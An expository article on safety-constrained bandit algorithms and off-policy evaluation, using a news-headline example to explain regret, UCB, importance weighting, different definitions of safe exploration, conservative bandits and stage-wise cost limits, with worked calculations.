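# Safety-constrained bandits and safe off-policy evaluation: what is guaranteed, and how far it carries over to security testing

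## What is a bandit problem, and what can "safe" mean in it?

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner, usually an algorithm, repeatedly picks one of several options and observes how well that option did, but not how the others would have done. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that look identical but pay out differently. Medical trials were the original motivation in the 1930s. Today websites use bandit algorithms to place advertisements, set prices and choose recommendations.

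A safety-constrained bandit problem adds a second quantity, harm, and a limit on it. The learner has to stay within the limit while it is still finding out which options are harmful. Off-policy evaluation avoids some of the trials by using records gathered under one decision rule to estimate how a new rule would perform. Both matter wherever a trial can do damage, as in security testing, where probing a live system for weaknesses may also bring it down.

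### Learning by trial

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses the example of a news site that picks a headline for each visitor to get as many clicks as possible. Suppose the site has two headlines for the same story, a plain one that 20% of readers would click and a lurid one that 40% would click. Each headline is an *arm*, or *action*. The reward is 1 if the reader clicks and 0 otherwise. The site does not know the two percentages, and after each visit it learns only whether the reader clicked the headline it showed.

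*Regret* is the usual measure of how well a learner does. Write m for the mean reward of the best action and μ(aₜ) for the mean reward of the action chosen in round t. Over T rounds,

regret = T·m − Σ μ(aₜ).

Showing the plain headline to 300 readers gives a regret of 60 clicks, however many of them actually clicked. Under a safety limit, regret is measured against the best policy that the limit permits, so the choice of limit also changes what counts as doing well.

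Often the learner has some information before it chooses an action, such as a reader's location or a patient's test results. This information is called the *context*. A headline may do well in one city and badly in another, so the learner looks for a good *policy*, a rule that gives each action a probability in each context.

A learner that always takes the action that has done best so far can get stuck on a worse one. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a small example. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 2 is better on average, giving a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the learner tries each action once and from then on takes the one with the higher average. With probability 1/4, its only trial of action 2 gives 0, so it never tries action 2 again and loses an average of 1/4 per round from then on. More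 data does not help, because all the new data concern action 1. If the learner saw both rewards in every round, the same rule would work. This makes safety difficult, because the learner can find out what an untried action does only by trying it or something similar enough.

The standard remedy is to attach a margin of error to each average and give little-tried actions the benefit of the doubt. The UCB rule (for "upper confidence bound") plays the action a with the largest value of

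average reward of a so far + √(2 log T / n(a)),

where n(a) is the number of times the learner has tried a. In a run of 10,000 rounds the second term is 0.43 after 100 tries and 0.09 after 2,500. An action can come out on top because it has paid well or because the learner has hardly tried it, and the second reason wears off with use. For K actions, the regret of UCB grows no faster than √(KT log(KT/δ)), up to a constant, with probability at least 1 − δ, as *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* proves. No algorithm can do better than order √(KT) in the worst case. The loss per round therefore shrinks towards zero.

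This kind of optimism does little damage when the worst outcome is a missed click. It is less attractive when actions can cause harm, and many safety-constrained algorithms instead use the pessimistic end of the interval for harm, treating each action as if it were as harmful as the data still allow.

### Judging a policy without running it

Suppose the site has for some time shown the plain headline with probability 0.8 and the lurid one with probability 0.2, and an editor wants to know what would happen with the proportions reversed. The policy that produced the records is the *logging policy*, and the one the editor has in mind is the *target policy*. Averaging the clicks in the log answers the wrong question, because the log contains too many plain headlines. The fix is to reweight. Each record gets an *importance weight*, the target policy's probability of the recorded action divided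 by the logging policy's, and the estimate is the average of weight times reward. In the notation of *Empirical Likelihood for Contextual Bandits* (2019), with π for the target policy, h for the logging policy and x for the context,

estimated value = (1/N) Σ wₙrₙ, where wₙ = π(aₙ | xₙ) / h(aₙ | xₙ).

This is the inverse-probability estimator, also known as inverse propensity scoring.

For example, a log of 100 records might contain 80 plain headlines with 16 clicks and 20 lurid ones with 8. The weights are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for plain headlines and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for lurid ones. The estimate is (0.25 × 16 + 4 × 8)/100 = 0.36 clicks per reader, which is exactly what the target policy would get (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4). The raw average of the log is 0.24.

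The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible logs is the right answer. According to *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016), it needs no assumption about how rewards depend on contexts and actions. The estimate from any single log can still be misleading. Chance could easily have given the lurid headline 25 showings instead of 20. With the click rates unchanged (15 clicks from 75 showings, 10 from 25), the estimate would rise to 0.44. Rarely logged actions have large weights, so small chance variations in their records can change the estimate a lot. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records and gives 0.37 on the same log, but it introduces some bias. Spear, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) propose a hybrid of the two methods in *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy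 evaluation in contextual bandits* and report that it helps most when the logging probabilities are wrong.

Reweighting requires *overlap*, which means that the logging policy sometimes takes every action the target policy would take. Without overlap, the estimate can be wrong with no warning. For a target policy that always picks one action in a given context, the version in *Taming the Monster* (2014) divides the reward by the logging probability when the policy agrees with the recorded action, and counts zero otherwise. If the site has never shown the lurid headline, the estimate for "always lurid" is zero. The same formula can estimate harm instead of reward, and then an estimate of zero makes the policy look safe.

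### What counts as safe

The headlines can also have a *cost*. Suppose the site sends them as notifications, and the lurid one makes a reader unsubscribe with probability 0.4, while the plain one never does. If each unsubscription has a cost of 1, the mean costs are 0.4 and 0. Suppose also that the *threshold* for the mean cost is 0.2. If the site knows beforehand that the plain headline's mean cost is below the threshold, that headline is a *safe action*, and the difference between the threshold and its mean cost, here 0.2, is the *slack*.

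One way to choose is to alternate between the headlines, and another is to flip a fair coin for each reader. Over 1,000 readers, each method shows the lurid headline about 500 times and loses about 200 subscribers. Whether either method is safe depends on the definition of "safe".

| Requirement | What must hold | Alternating | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss against a baseline | After every round, total mean cost so far is at most the baseline's plus 0.2 per round | Passes if plain goes first | Fails sooner or later |
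| Total budget | Total cost at the end is at most 0.2 per round | Passes on average | Passes on average |
| Stage-wise limit, randomized decision | In every round, the policy's average cost is at most 0.2 | Fails in 500 rounds | Passes |
| Stage-wise limit, chosen action | In every round, the chosen action's mean cost is at most 0.2 | Fails in 500 rounds | Fails in about 500 rounds |
| Realized cost | In every round, the actual cost is at most 0.2 with probability 1 − δ | Probability 0.6 in lurid rounds | Probability 0.8 |
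| Total violation | The sum of all excesses over 0.2 grows more slowly than the number of rounds | Fails: 100, and proportional to the run | 0 or about 100, depending on what one counts |

Loss against a baseline and a total budget are both *cumulative constraints*, under which good rounds can offset bad ones. The usual baseline requirement concerns reward. *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) describes a form in which the learner's total mean reward must at every point stay above a fixed fraction of what a trusted *baseline policy* would have earned. If the baseline is "always plain", the lurid headline can never breach this limit, because it earns more clicks, so the requirement protects the site's traffic but not its subscribers. The table therefore applies the same running limit to cost, which makes the order of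 headlines matter. Starting with the lurid headline puts the total cost at 0.4 after one reader, against an allowance of 0.2. With the coin, lurid headlines are certain to outnumber plain ones at some point in a long enough run, which also breaches the limit.

A total budget limits only the sum over the whole run. The standard example is bandits with knapsacks, in which each action uses up some of a fixed resource. Chen and colleagues point out that an optimal plan may take the harmful action until the allowance is gone and then switch, which here means showing lurid headlines to the first 500 readers. A plan that meets the budget on average can also exceed it in a particular run. Alternating headlines loses 200 subscribers on average, with a standard deviation of about 11, so it breaks a strict cap of 200 nearly half the time.

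A *stage-wise constraint* is one that each round's decision must meet separately. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) studies two versions. One limits the mean cost of the action the learner actually takes. The other limits the mean cost averaged over the policy's own randomness. The coin flip satisfies only the second, because its average cost of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 is just within the limit, but half the readers receive a headline with twice the permitted mean cost.

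When trying one arm reveals nothing about the others, the only way to learn whether the lurid headline is harmful is to show it, and showing it may already breach the constraint. Pacchiano and colleagues conclude that the stricter version is unsolvable in that setting, and they also consider it overly conservative in many applications. The randomized version avoids the problem by choosing the unknown action with a small probability and a safe one the rest of the time.

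Chen and colleagues object that a randomized policy is safe only on average, and their objection applies well beyond the early, exploratory rounds. Under the randomized limit, the coin flip is the *best permitted policy*, earning 0.3 clicks per reader against 0.2 for the plain headline alone. A learner with low regret must therefore keep showing the lurid headline to about half of all readers, however much it has learned. Chen and colleagues give the example of a clinical trial that alternates useless placebos with effective but harmful doses. Whether they are right seems to depend on who bears the harm. An average is a fair summary if one party absorbs every round, as a company does with the load on its servers, but not if each round is a different patient.

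All the stage-wise limits so far concern mean costs, and no reader unsubscribes by 0.4. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, put the limit on the *realized cost* C, the harm that occurs in the round: P(C ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ, where τ is the threshold. A third headline that drove away 15% of its readers would satisfy every limit on mean cost in the table and fail this one for any δ below 0.15. Their motive is that an action can affect the spread of outcomes as well as the average, as when a larger dose or a faster robot movement has less predictable effects. In their model, with an action at full strength and noise whose tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation κ, it is enough that

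mean cost + κ√(2 log(1/δ)) ≤ τ.

With κ = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the added margin is 0.12, so if the threshold is 0.2, the mean cost can be at most 0.08.

A limit on total violation allows some breaches but caps their sum, and the result depends heavily on how they are added. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) defines two totals. In the signed total, a round 0.2 under the threshold cancels a round 0.2 over it; in the positive total, only the excesses count. Alternation scores 0 on the first and 500 × 0.2 = 100 on the second. The "soft" requirement in *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) is that the positive total grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average breach approaches zero. Both papers compute the excess from the policy, not from the action drawn from it, so the coin flip scores 0. Chen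 and colleagues use the chosen action, so the coin flip also scores about 100. Any such limit leaves room for early mistakes, which is acceptable when small harms are bearable but not when the first breach would be catastrophic.

### What "with probability 1 − δ" covers

Most of the guarantees in this field hold "with probability at least 1 − δ". In a typical proof, the phrase refers to a single event in which the *confidence sets*, which hold the values still compatible with the data, contain the true values in every round of the run. Slivkins calls this the clean event, and once a proof has assumed it, the remaining steps need no further probabilistic argument. For a stage-wise limit on mean cost, δ = 0.05 therefore means that at least 95% of runs contain no breach, not that breaches occur in 5% of rounds. The theorem gives no information about the other runs, in which the learner might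 exceed the limit once by a small amount or in every round by a large amount.

The probability also applies to one particular kind of cost. A guarantee about mean cost does not bound the realized cost, so Dragazis and Pacchiano use separate numbers, δ for the noise in a round's cost and δ′ for the error in the learner's estimate. Their δ applies to each round separately, so δ = 0.05 allows about 50 breaches in 1,000 rounds. To cover all 1,000 rounds at once, one can divide δ by 1,000, because the chance of at least one breach is at most the sum of the chances for each round (the union bound). The margin in the calculation above then rises from 0.12 to 0.22, which is more than the whole threshold, so even an action with a mean cost of zero no longer qualifies at full strength.

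Another gap is that a bound for one policy fixed in advance does not cover a policy picked because it scored best. If an analyst evaluates 20 candidate policies on independent data, each with a 95% interval, the chance that at least one interval misses the truth can be as high as 64%, and a candidate whose interval lies above its true value is more likely to rank first. The intervals therefore have to hold for all the candidates together. The union bound achieves this without widening the intervals much, since for well-behaved noise the width grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates.

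Finally, the proof guarantees its probability bound only under the assumptions of a model. The main theorems of Pacchiano and colleagues assume, among other things, that costs are linear in the features of an action, that the noise has tails with a known bound, and that the learner has a safe action from the start. δ does not include the chance that one of these assumptions is false, so choosing a smaller δ widens the safety margins but does not reduce that chance.

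## Can a learner explore without losing much against a trusted baseline?

A company whose website already earns money can lose revenue while a learning algorithm explores. UCB tries poor actions freely at first, so early losses can be heavy even when regret over the whole run is small. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a manager who wants to test new versions of a landing page but cannot let revenue fall more than 10% below its current level at any time. Restricting the experiment to 10% of the traffic would meet that limit, but the new page would still get only 10% of the traffic however good it turned out to be.

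Their alternative is a running limit. Let μ₀ be the mean reward of the baseline action and α the fraction of it that the company is willing to lose. After every round t,

total mean reward so far ≥ (1 − α) μ₀ t.

This is a cumulative constraint, so the learner can save up reward in some rounds and spend it on exploration in others.

### Saving up for exploration

The algorithm, Conservative UCB, first picks the action that ordinary UCB would play. It then computes the lowest total the learner could have at the end of the round if it played that action. This total counts the baseline at its known mean and every other action at the lower end of its confidence interval, or at zero if the interval extends below zero. If the total meets the limit, the learner plays the UCB action. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

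Suppose half of all visitors click on the current page, so μ₀ = 0.5, and let α = 0.1. The total must then stay at or above 0.45 per round. Each round with the current page adds 0.5, which is 0.05 more than required. A new page without any data counts as zero, so a round with it falls 0.45 short, and it takes nine rounds with the current page to make up the difference. The learner can therefore first try the new page in round 10, when the total and the requirement are both 4.5. As long as the new page counts as zero, it can appear in one round out of ten.

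The allowance grows with the evidence, because the check revalues past trials as well as the next one. Trials that counted as zero at first receive credit once the lower limit rises. For a single new page, the simplest margin of error that Wu and colleagues offer is √(2 log(n³/δ)/n) after n trials. With δ = 0.05 and an observed click rate that stays at 0.6, the check works out as follows.

| Trials of the new page | Lower limit on its click rate | Baseline rounds needed by then |
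|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 450 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 860 |
| 400 | 0.28 | 1,390 |
| 650 | 0.34 | 1,465 |
| 1,000 | 0.38 | 1,356 |
| 2,000 | 0.44 | 425 |
| 2,500 | 0.45 | none |

The requirement peaks at about 1,465 baseline rounds, and a learner that has played that many never has to go back to the old page. The combined margin of error over n trials grows roughly with √n, whereas a page that beats the limit builds up a surplus in proportion to n, so the surplus eventually wins. (The margin allows for noisier rewards than clicks. One fitted to clicks would be half as wide and would bring the peak below 300.)

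If the new page's click rate were 0.3, the upper end of its interval would drop below 0.5 after about 1,200 trials, and UCB would stop proposing it. By then the learner would also have played about 8,500 baseline rounds, which lose nothing because the old page is better.

### The price of caution

When the new page is better, each baseline round loses 0.1 clicks, so the 1,465 rounds cost about 147 clicks. The figure is the same for a run of ten thousand rounds and a run of ten million. For K alternatives, Wu and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the constraint holds in every round and the regret is at most of order

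√(KTL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L grows logarithmically with the number of rounds T. The first term is the regret of UCB without any constraint, and the second is the added price of safety.

The safety constraint adds a term to Conservative UCB's regret bound rather than multiplying the bound, and this matters a good deal. A simpler method, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, plays the baseline until it has built up enough slack to cover the worst that UCB could do over the whole run before it explores. Its regret bound is of order √(KT)/(αμ₀), up to logarithms. With αμ₀ = 0.05, four alternatives and a million rounds, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds are 40,000 for BudgetFirst and 2,000 + 80 for Conservative UCB.

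No algorithm can avoid the second term altogether. Wu and colleagues show that any learner that meets the constraint must, in some environment, have regret of at least order K/(αμ₀), even if the constraint applies only at the end of the run. In their simulations, an algorithm that ignored the constraint until the last round had lower regret than Conservative UCB because it could explore early, a difference that the worst-case rates don't reflect.

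A smaller α makes the learner play the baseline for more rounds. In the landing-page example, halving α to 0.05 raises the number of baseline rounds from 1,465 to about 3,700. If α is as small as 1/T, the allowance for the whole run is a constant and the learner can hardly explore.

### Contexts and more complicated models

A real landing page would vary with the visitor. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) describes each action in each context by a list of numerical features and assumes that the mean reward is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights. The algorithm keeps a confidence set for the weights. Before taking an optimistic action, it computes the lowest total reward the learner could have under any weights in that set, and it takes the action only if that total still meets the baseline constraint. Since all actions share the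 same weights, trying one page also narrows the uncertainty about others.

The proof follows the same contest between √n and n as the table. For d features, it bounds the number of baseline rounds by a term of order

d² / (αr(Δ + αr)),

up to logarithms, where r is the least the baseline earns in a round and Δ is the least by which it falls short of the best action. The bound does not grow with T. It also explains the effect of α. When the baseline is clearly worse than the best action, halving α roughly doubles the number of baseline rounds. When the baseline is nearly optimal, halving α roughly quadruples it, but each of those rounds then loses very little. The landing page lies between these cases, with a factor of about 2.5.

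Kazerouni and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated actions with four features each, using the tenth-best action as the baseline. In 1,000 runs with δ = 0.001, their algorithm never violated the constraint in the first 1,000 rounds. The unconstrained version violated it in a significant share of those rounds, especially when α was small. A second version of the algorithm works when the baseline's reward is unknown. It compares the lowest plausible reward from the learner's own choices with the highest plausible reward the baseline would have earned in their place. The regret still grows with T at the same rate, but the bound on the regret added by the constraint is now of order 1/α² even when the baseline is clearly suboptimal.

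Weighted sums are often too simple, and for general functions such as neural networks it is hard to keep a valid confidence set. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2025), in *Conservative Contextual Bandits*, avoid the need for one. They work with costs, so the learner's total must stay below (1 + α) times the baseline's. Their method predicts the cost of every action by regression and picks at random, giving actions with higher predicted costs smaller probabilities. The safety check adds up the predicted costs and then adds a margin for the total prediction error,

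16√(m(R + log(4/δ))),

where m is the number of exploratory rounds so far and R bounds how much worse the regression predicts than the best function in its class. For neural networks the regret is of order √(KT) + K/α, up to logarithms, and a second algorithm replaces T in the first term with the total cost of the best policy, which may be far smaller.

However, the constants are large. R is at least 1 in the theorem, so with δ = 0.05 the margin after one exploratory round is already 37. If the baseline's mean cost is 0.5, α is 0.1 and the next action has a predicted cost of 0.5, the learner needs about 740 baseline rounds before it can explore a second time. The theorem also assumes that the true cost function is one the regression can represent. Deb and colleagues report that on real data their algorithms beat earlier conservative methods and stayed within the limit.

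A stage-wise limit applies in every round, so the learner cannot use surplus reward from earlier rounds to cover later exploration. An untried landing page whose reward is assumed to be zero would then fail the check every time. Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall (2025), in *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, avoid this problem by using actions that can be blended, such as doses or control settings. Early on, the learner plays the baseline action with a random change small enough to keep the mean reward above (1 − α) times the baseline's, whatever the direction of the change. N agents test the same action and pool their observations by exchanging messages with neighbours, which improves the regret by a factor of about √N, while the per-round limit adds only lower-order terms. Lin and Moothedath (2026), in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*,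 use similar blending for many related tasks whose unknown weights share a common structure. They assume that the features of the chosen actions are drawn at random from a normal distribution. They acknowledge that this is restrictive after the first phase, when the learner starts to choose actions by their estimated reward.

### When an adversary sets the rewards

So far, each action in a given context has had a fixed mean reward. In the adversarial setting, rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round, so the learner can't be certain of the next reward from past trials. Wu and colleagues assume that the baseline always gives a reward of exactly μ₀. The learner adds up the rewards it has received and explores only if the limit would still hold after a reward of zero. This ensures that the limit always holds, but the added regret rises from order 1/(αμ₀) to order 1/(αμ₀)², or from 20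 to 400 in the landing-page example. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the adversarial problem makes this increase unavoidable or a better method could avoid it.

All these limits let the permitted loss grow with time. With α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5, it reaches 500 clicks after 10,000 rounds. A company might prefer to cap its total expected loss against the baseline at a constant, say 5 clicks, however long the run. Under bandit feedback, if the baseline is a single fixed action, such a cap can keep the learner on the baseline even when another action is better. Suppose the new page has a click rate of 0.49. Each trial loses 0.01 clicks on average, so a learner that respects the cap can make at most 500 trials on average in the entire run. If the rate is instead 0.51, the learner should switch permanently. But after 500 trials the standard error of the observed rate is about 0.022, more than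 the 0.02 difference between the two cases. The learner often cannot tell them apart, so when the new page is better, it will often stay with the old one and get 0.01 fewer clicks per round, on average, than the new page would bring.

Its regret then grows in proportion to T, even though the example has no adversary. *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) works out how much regret against other actions a learner must accept in return for low regret against one. *Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) cites the extreme case of that result, in which constant regret against one fixed action forces linear regret in the worst case.

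A learner that sees only the result of the action it takes can get stuck on the baseline, because playing the baseline yields no information about the alternatives. With full information, the learner sees after each round what every action would have earned, so it can learn about the alternatives while playing the baseline. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) uses this in an algorithm called COMPASS-Hedge. The algorithm runs Hedge, a standard method that shifts probability towards actions with low past losses. It follows Hedge with probability p and the baseline otherwise.

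Suppose first that Hedge's total loss can exceed that of the best fixed action by at most R. The learner starts by putting weight p = 1/R on Hedge and the rest on the baseline. Hedge can fall at most R behind the baseline, so the mixture can fall at most 1 behind. The learner doubles p and restarts Hedge only when the baseline's recorded loss exceeds the best action's by more than 2R. At that point Hedge is at least R ahead of the baseline, so the mixture has gained at least 1. The next phase can lose at most 2 and must gain at least 2 before p doubles again. After three completed phases, the learner has gained at least 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 and risks losing at most 8, so it is never more than 1 behind the baseline overall.

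The actual algorithm is not given R. It starts with a low estimate and restarts with a higher one when Hedge does worse than expected. These restarts, together with some slack in each phase, weaken the guarantee from a constant to order log² T. Up to logarithms, regret against the best action is of order √T under adversarial losses and 1/Δ when losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, where Δ is now the gap between the best and second-best actions. The first bound assumes that the adversary's losses do not react too strongly to the learner's past choices, and the second assumes that there is only one best action. Hu and colleagues tested the algorithm on daily returns of S&P 500 stocks from 2015 to 2024, with a market index fund as the benchmark. It stayed close to the fund and tracked Nvidia, the best single stock in hindsight. The method suits a stock market because every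 price is public, but a website's operator cannot see how visitors would have reacted to a page they never saw.

Prudent-Banker returns to bandit feedback but requires a different kind of baseline, a policy that gives every action a probability of at least some q > 0. Following the baseline therefore also produces data about every alternative. The learner reweights these data by the probabilities with which it chose the actions, then explores more in phases, much as COMPASS-Hedge does. Hu and colleagues prove constant expected regret against the baseline and worst-case regret of order √(T/q), up to logarithms. No algorithm with the same safety guarantee can do substantially better in the worst case. With q = 0.01, the worst-case bound grows as 10√T, up to logarithms.

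Their algorithm, Prudent-Banker, also handles delayed feedback. The learner may have incurred losses that have not yet been reported, so the algorithm requires stronger evidence against the baseline when more feedback is outstanding. With a total delay of D, the regret against the baseline is of order log D, and the worst-case regret gains a term of order √(D/q). In simulations with 100 actions and 50,000 rounds, the gap to the baseline stayed bounded with and without delays. The baseline put about 90% of its probability on the best fixed action, which Hu and colleagues chose to favour the competing algorithms.

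### Good totals and bad rounds

A baseline policy that tries every action is an odd standard of safety. With q = 0.01, it takes each action at least 100 times on average in 10,000 rounds, including any that does serious damage. A learner with constant regret against this baseline matches its average loss but may also cause as many accidents.

The same difficulty arises with ordinary baselines. Deb and colleagues replace reward with cost, which accounts for harms such as lost subscribers but treats the baseline's own harm as acceptable. If the current policy drives away 2% of a million readers, α = 0.1 lets the learner drive away 22,000. If the current policy drives away nobody, the allowance is zero, and the learner may not explore any action that might drive readers away. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the baseline's cost has a positive minimum, and the regret bound goes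 to infinity as that minimum approaches zero.

Savings can also allow a long run of bad rounds. After 9,000 rounds with the old landing page, the learner has saved 450 clicks. It could then show a page that nobody clicks for 1,000 rounds in a row without breaking the limit, since 4,500 clicks in 10,000 rounds is exactly the required 0.45 per round. Conservative UCB would normally stop showing such a page after about 140 trials, but because of its rule for choosing high-reward pages, not because of the constraint. A learner that had found a better page would have saved more and could lose more later. For a firm with steady bills to pay, 140 rounds without revenue may be worse than a slightly lower average throughout. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) lists constraints motivated directly by particular applications as future work.

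Wu and colleagues' main theorem covers mean rewards rather than actual ones, so it does not quite protect the revenue their manager needs. A page with a click rate of 0.5 gets no click from its first visitor half the time, so even the baseline would often break a limit on actual clicks at once. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) can place the limit on actual reward because it assumes that the baseline gives a known, constant reward.

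## Can every single decision be kept within a safety limit?

A cumulative limit lets a learner offset bad rounds with good ones, which doesn't help when a single bad round does the damage. For example, a power company that steers demand through prices has to keep the load within the capacity of its lines at every moment, however light the load was the day before. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) uses the power grid to motivate a stage-wise constraint, which each decision must meet separately.

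In the basic problem, the learner chooses an action in each round and then observes a noisy reward and a noisy cost for that action alone. It tries to collect as much reward as possible while keeping the mean cost of every decision at or below a threshold τ. The limit applies from round one, before the learner has any data, so the learner needs a safe action to start from. Pacchiano and colleagues assume that it knows one, along with its mean cost c₀ < τ and mean reward r₀. If the learner knows only that the action is safe, it can estimate both means by playing the action for a while.

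### Optimistic about reward, pessimistic about cost

Most algorithms for this problem repeat the same five steps:

1. Fit the reward and the cost of each action to the data so far, for instance by least squares.
2. Build a confidence set around each fit, large enough that with probability at least 1 − δ the sets contain the true reward and cost functions in every round.
3. Work out the worst plausible cost of each possible decision, and permit only those decisions for which it is at most τ.
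4. Among the permitted decisions, take the one with the highest plausible reward.
5. Observe the reward and the cost, add them to the data and start again.

Safety comes entirely from step 3. As long as the confidence set contains the true cost function, no permitted decision has a true mean cost above τ. The safe action always passes the test, so the learner always has at least one permitted decision. Step 4 leads the learner to try permitted decisions that it knows little about. The results shrink the confidence sets, so more decisions pass the test.

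A "decision" here can be a single action or a policy that chooses randomly among several actions. With separate arms, it must be a policy, because the learner can never permit an untried arm on its own.

### How an unknown action gets its first trials

Suppose the safe action has a mean cost of 0.1 and the threshold is 0.2. All the learner knows about a second action is that its mean cost is at most 1. If the learner plays the second action with probability p and the safe one otherwise, the worst plausible average cost is

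0.1 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 0.1 + 0.9p.

This stays within 0.2 as long as p is at most 1/9. In general, if u is the upper end of the confidence interval for the unknown action's cost, the largest permitted probability is

p = (τ − c₀)/(u − c₀).

Once u falls to 0.3, the learner may play the action half the time, and once u reaches 0.2, it may play the action every time. Suppose the action's observed cost stays at 0.15 and the learner always plays the action with the largest permitted probability. With two arms, 100,000 rounds, δ = 0.05 and the margin of error that Pacchiano and colleagues use, that probability rises as follows.

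| Trials of the unknown action | Upper limit on its cost | Largest permitted probability | Rounds needed by then, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 800 |
| 400 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 2,100 |
| 1,475 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 4,800 |
| 5,000 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 10,300 |
| 13,300 | 0.20 | 1 | 19,500 |

The action was always within the limit, but the learner needs almost 20,000 rounds to establish this. The final part of the process takes longest because the action's true cost is only 0.05 below the threshold. If that gap were half as large, four times as many trials would be needed.

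The calculation hardly changes with more than two arms. Pacchiano and colleagues show that there is always a best permitted mixture that uses at most two arms, so the learner can find one by comparing all the pairs. With m separate cost limits, such a mixture needs at most m + 1 arms.

As with the coin flip between headlines, the limit applies only to the average over the learner's random choice of action. If the unknown action has a mean cost of 1, one round in nine has a mean cost five times the threshold. In a clinical trial, the learner must still keep the average risk within the limit for each patient, given that patient's characteristics. It cannot offset a bigger risk to a frail patient with a smaller risk to a robust one.

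The same arithmetic works for a limit on the chosen action itself if the learner can blend actions instead of choosing between them at random. If costs are linear, a treatment one-ninth of the way from the safe dose to the unknown one has a worst plausible cost of 0.2, and the learner can use its result to learn about the full dose. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore require that every blend of the safe action with any other action be available, which is usually possible for doses and prices but not for headlines. They also point out that the approach does not work for nonlinear costs in general, where some safe actions may be impossible to explore safely.

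### When the learner has to rule out the best decision

Early in a run, step 3 often excludes the best permitted decision, because its true cost is within the limit but its worst plausible cost is not. The usual proof of low regret then fails. In ordinary UCB, the chosen decision's highest plausible reward is at least the true reward of the best decision. The loss in a round is therefore no greater than the gap between the chosen decision's highest plausible reward and its true reward, and these gaps add up to order √T. If the best decision is not among the candidates, the chosen decision's highest plausible reward may be lower than the best decision's true reward, so the gap no longer bounds the loss.

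Amani and colleagues solve the problem by having the learner explore first. For T′ rounds, it plays random actions from a small region that is safe for every possible parameter value. It then starts the five-step loop. The exploratory rounds add regret of order T′. After them, the error in the boundary of the permitted set is of order 1/√T′, which adds regret of about T/√T′ over the remaining rounds. The two amounts balance when T′ is of order T^(2/3), so the total regret is of that order too. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, this is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T.

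They also prove regret of order √T when the best permitted action lies below the threshold by a known positive amount. A much shorter exploration phase, of order log T, is then enough to bring that action into the permitted set. But their actions form a convex set and their losses are linear, so if the best permitted action lies strictly inside the limit, no action beyond the limit would be better. The faster rate therefore applies only when the constraint excludes no better actions. When the distance is unknown, they suggest estimating it during exploration, which did well in a simulation but has no proven faster rate.

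In a 2021 paper, Pacchiano and colleagues removed the exploration phase and obtained a bound of order √T for linear rewards and costs in general. Their later work sharpens the bound. Their method strengthens the optimism in step 4 until it makes up for the missing decision.

Let w be the margin of error on the best decision's cost. Its true cost is at most τ, so its worst plausible cost is at most τ + 2w: the estimate may be too high by w, and the algorithm then adds another w. By the mixing formula, the learner may play this decision with a probability of at least

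γ = s/(s + 2w),

where s = τ − c₀ is the slack. For the rest of the time it plays the safe action, so the mixture earns up to (1 − γ)(1 − r₀) less than the best decision, given that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The margin of error on the reward is at least w as well. If the algorithm multiplies this margin by a factor α, one margin covers the error in the estimate, and the surplus adds at least γ(α − 1)w to the mixture's plausible reward. The surplus covers the loss whenever

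α ≥ 1 + 2(1 − r₀)/s.

The margin w cancels, so one factor works throughout the run. With a slack of 0.1 and a safe reward of 0.2, the factor is 17. For example, when w = 0.05, the worst plausible cost is 0.3, so the learner can play the best decision half the time and loses up to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The surplus is 0.5 × 16 × 0.05 = 0.4, which equals that loss. If the slack shrinks to 0.01, the learner can play the best decision less often, and the factor rises to 161.

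A larger factor doesn't weaken the safety guarantee, since step 3 does not use it. But it makes the learner chase uncertain rewards for longer, and the regret bound rises in proportion. Up to logarithms, the bound is of order

(1 + (1 − r₀)/s) √(KT)

for K separate arms, and the same expression with d√T in place of √(KT) for linear models with d features. With several cost limits, the smallest slack counts. In the conservative bandits of the previous section, safety added a term that grew only logarithmically with T. Here it multiplies the whole bound, because the learner can't save up for a full trial of an unknown action.

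The constants in the regret bound of Pacchiano and colleagues are large enough to matter. For two arms, δ = 0.05, a slack of 0.1 and a safe reward of 0.2, the bound is about 863,000 after a million rounds, while a learner that always played the safe action could lose at most 800,000. After ten million rounds, the bound is about 2.9 million and that learner could lose up to 8 million, so the bound does eventually rule out always playing the safe action. It seems best to read the bound as describing how regret grows, not as a forecast for a run of ordinary length.

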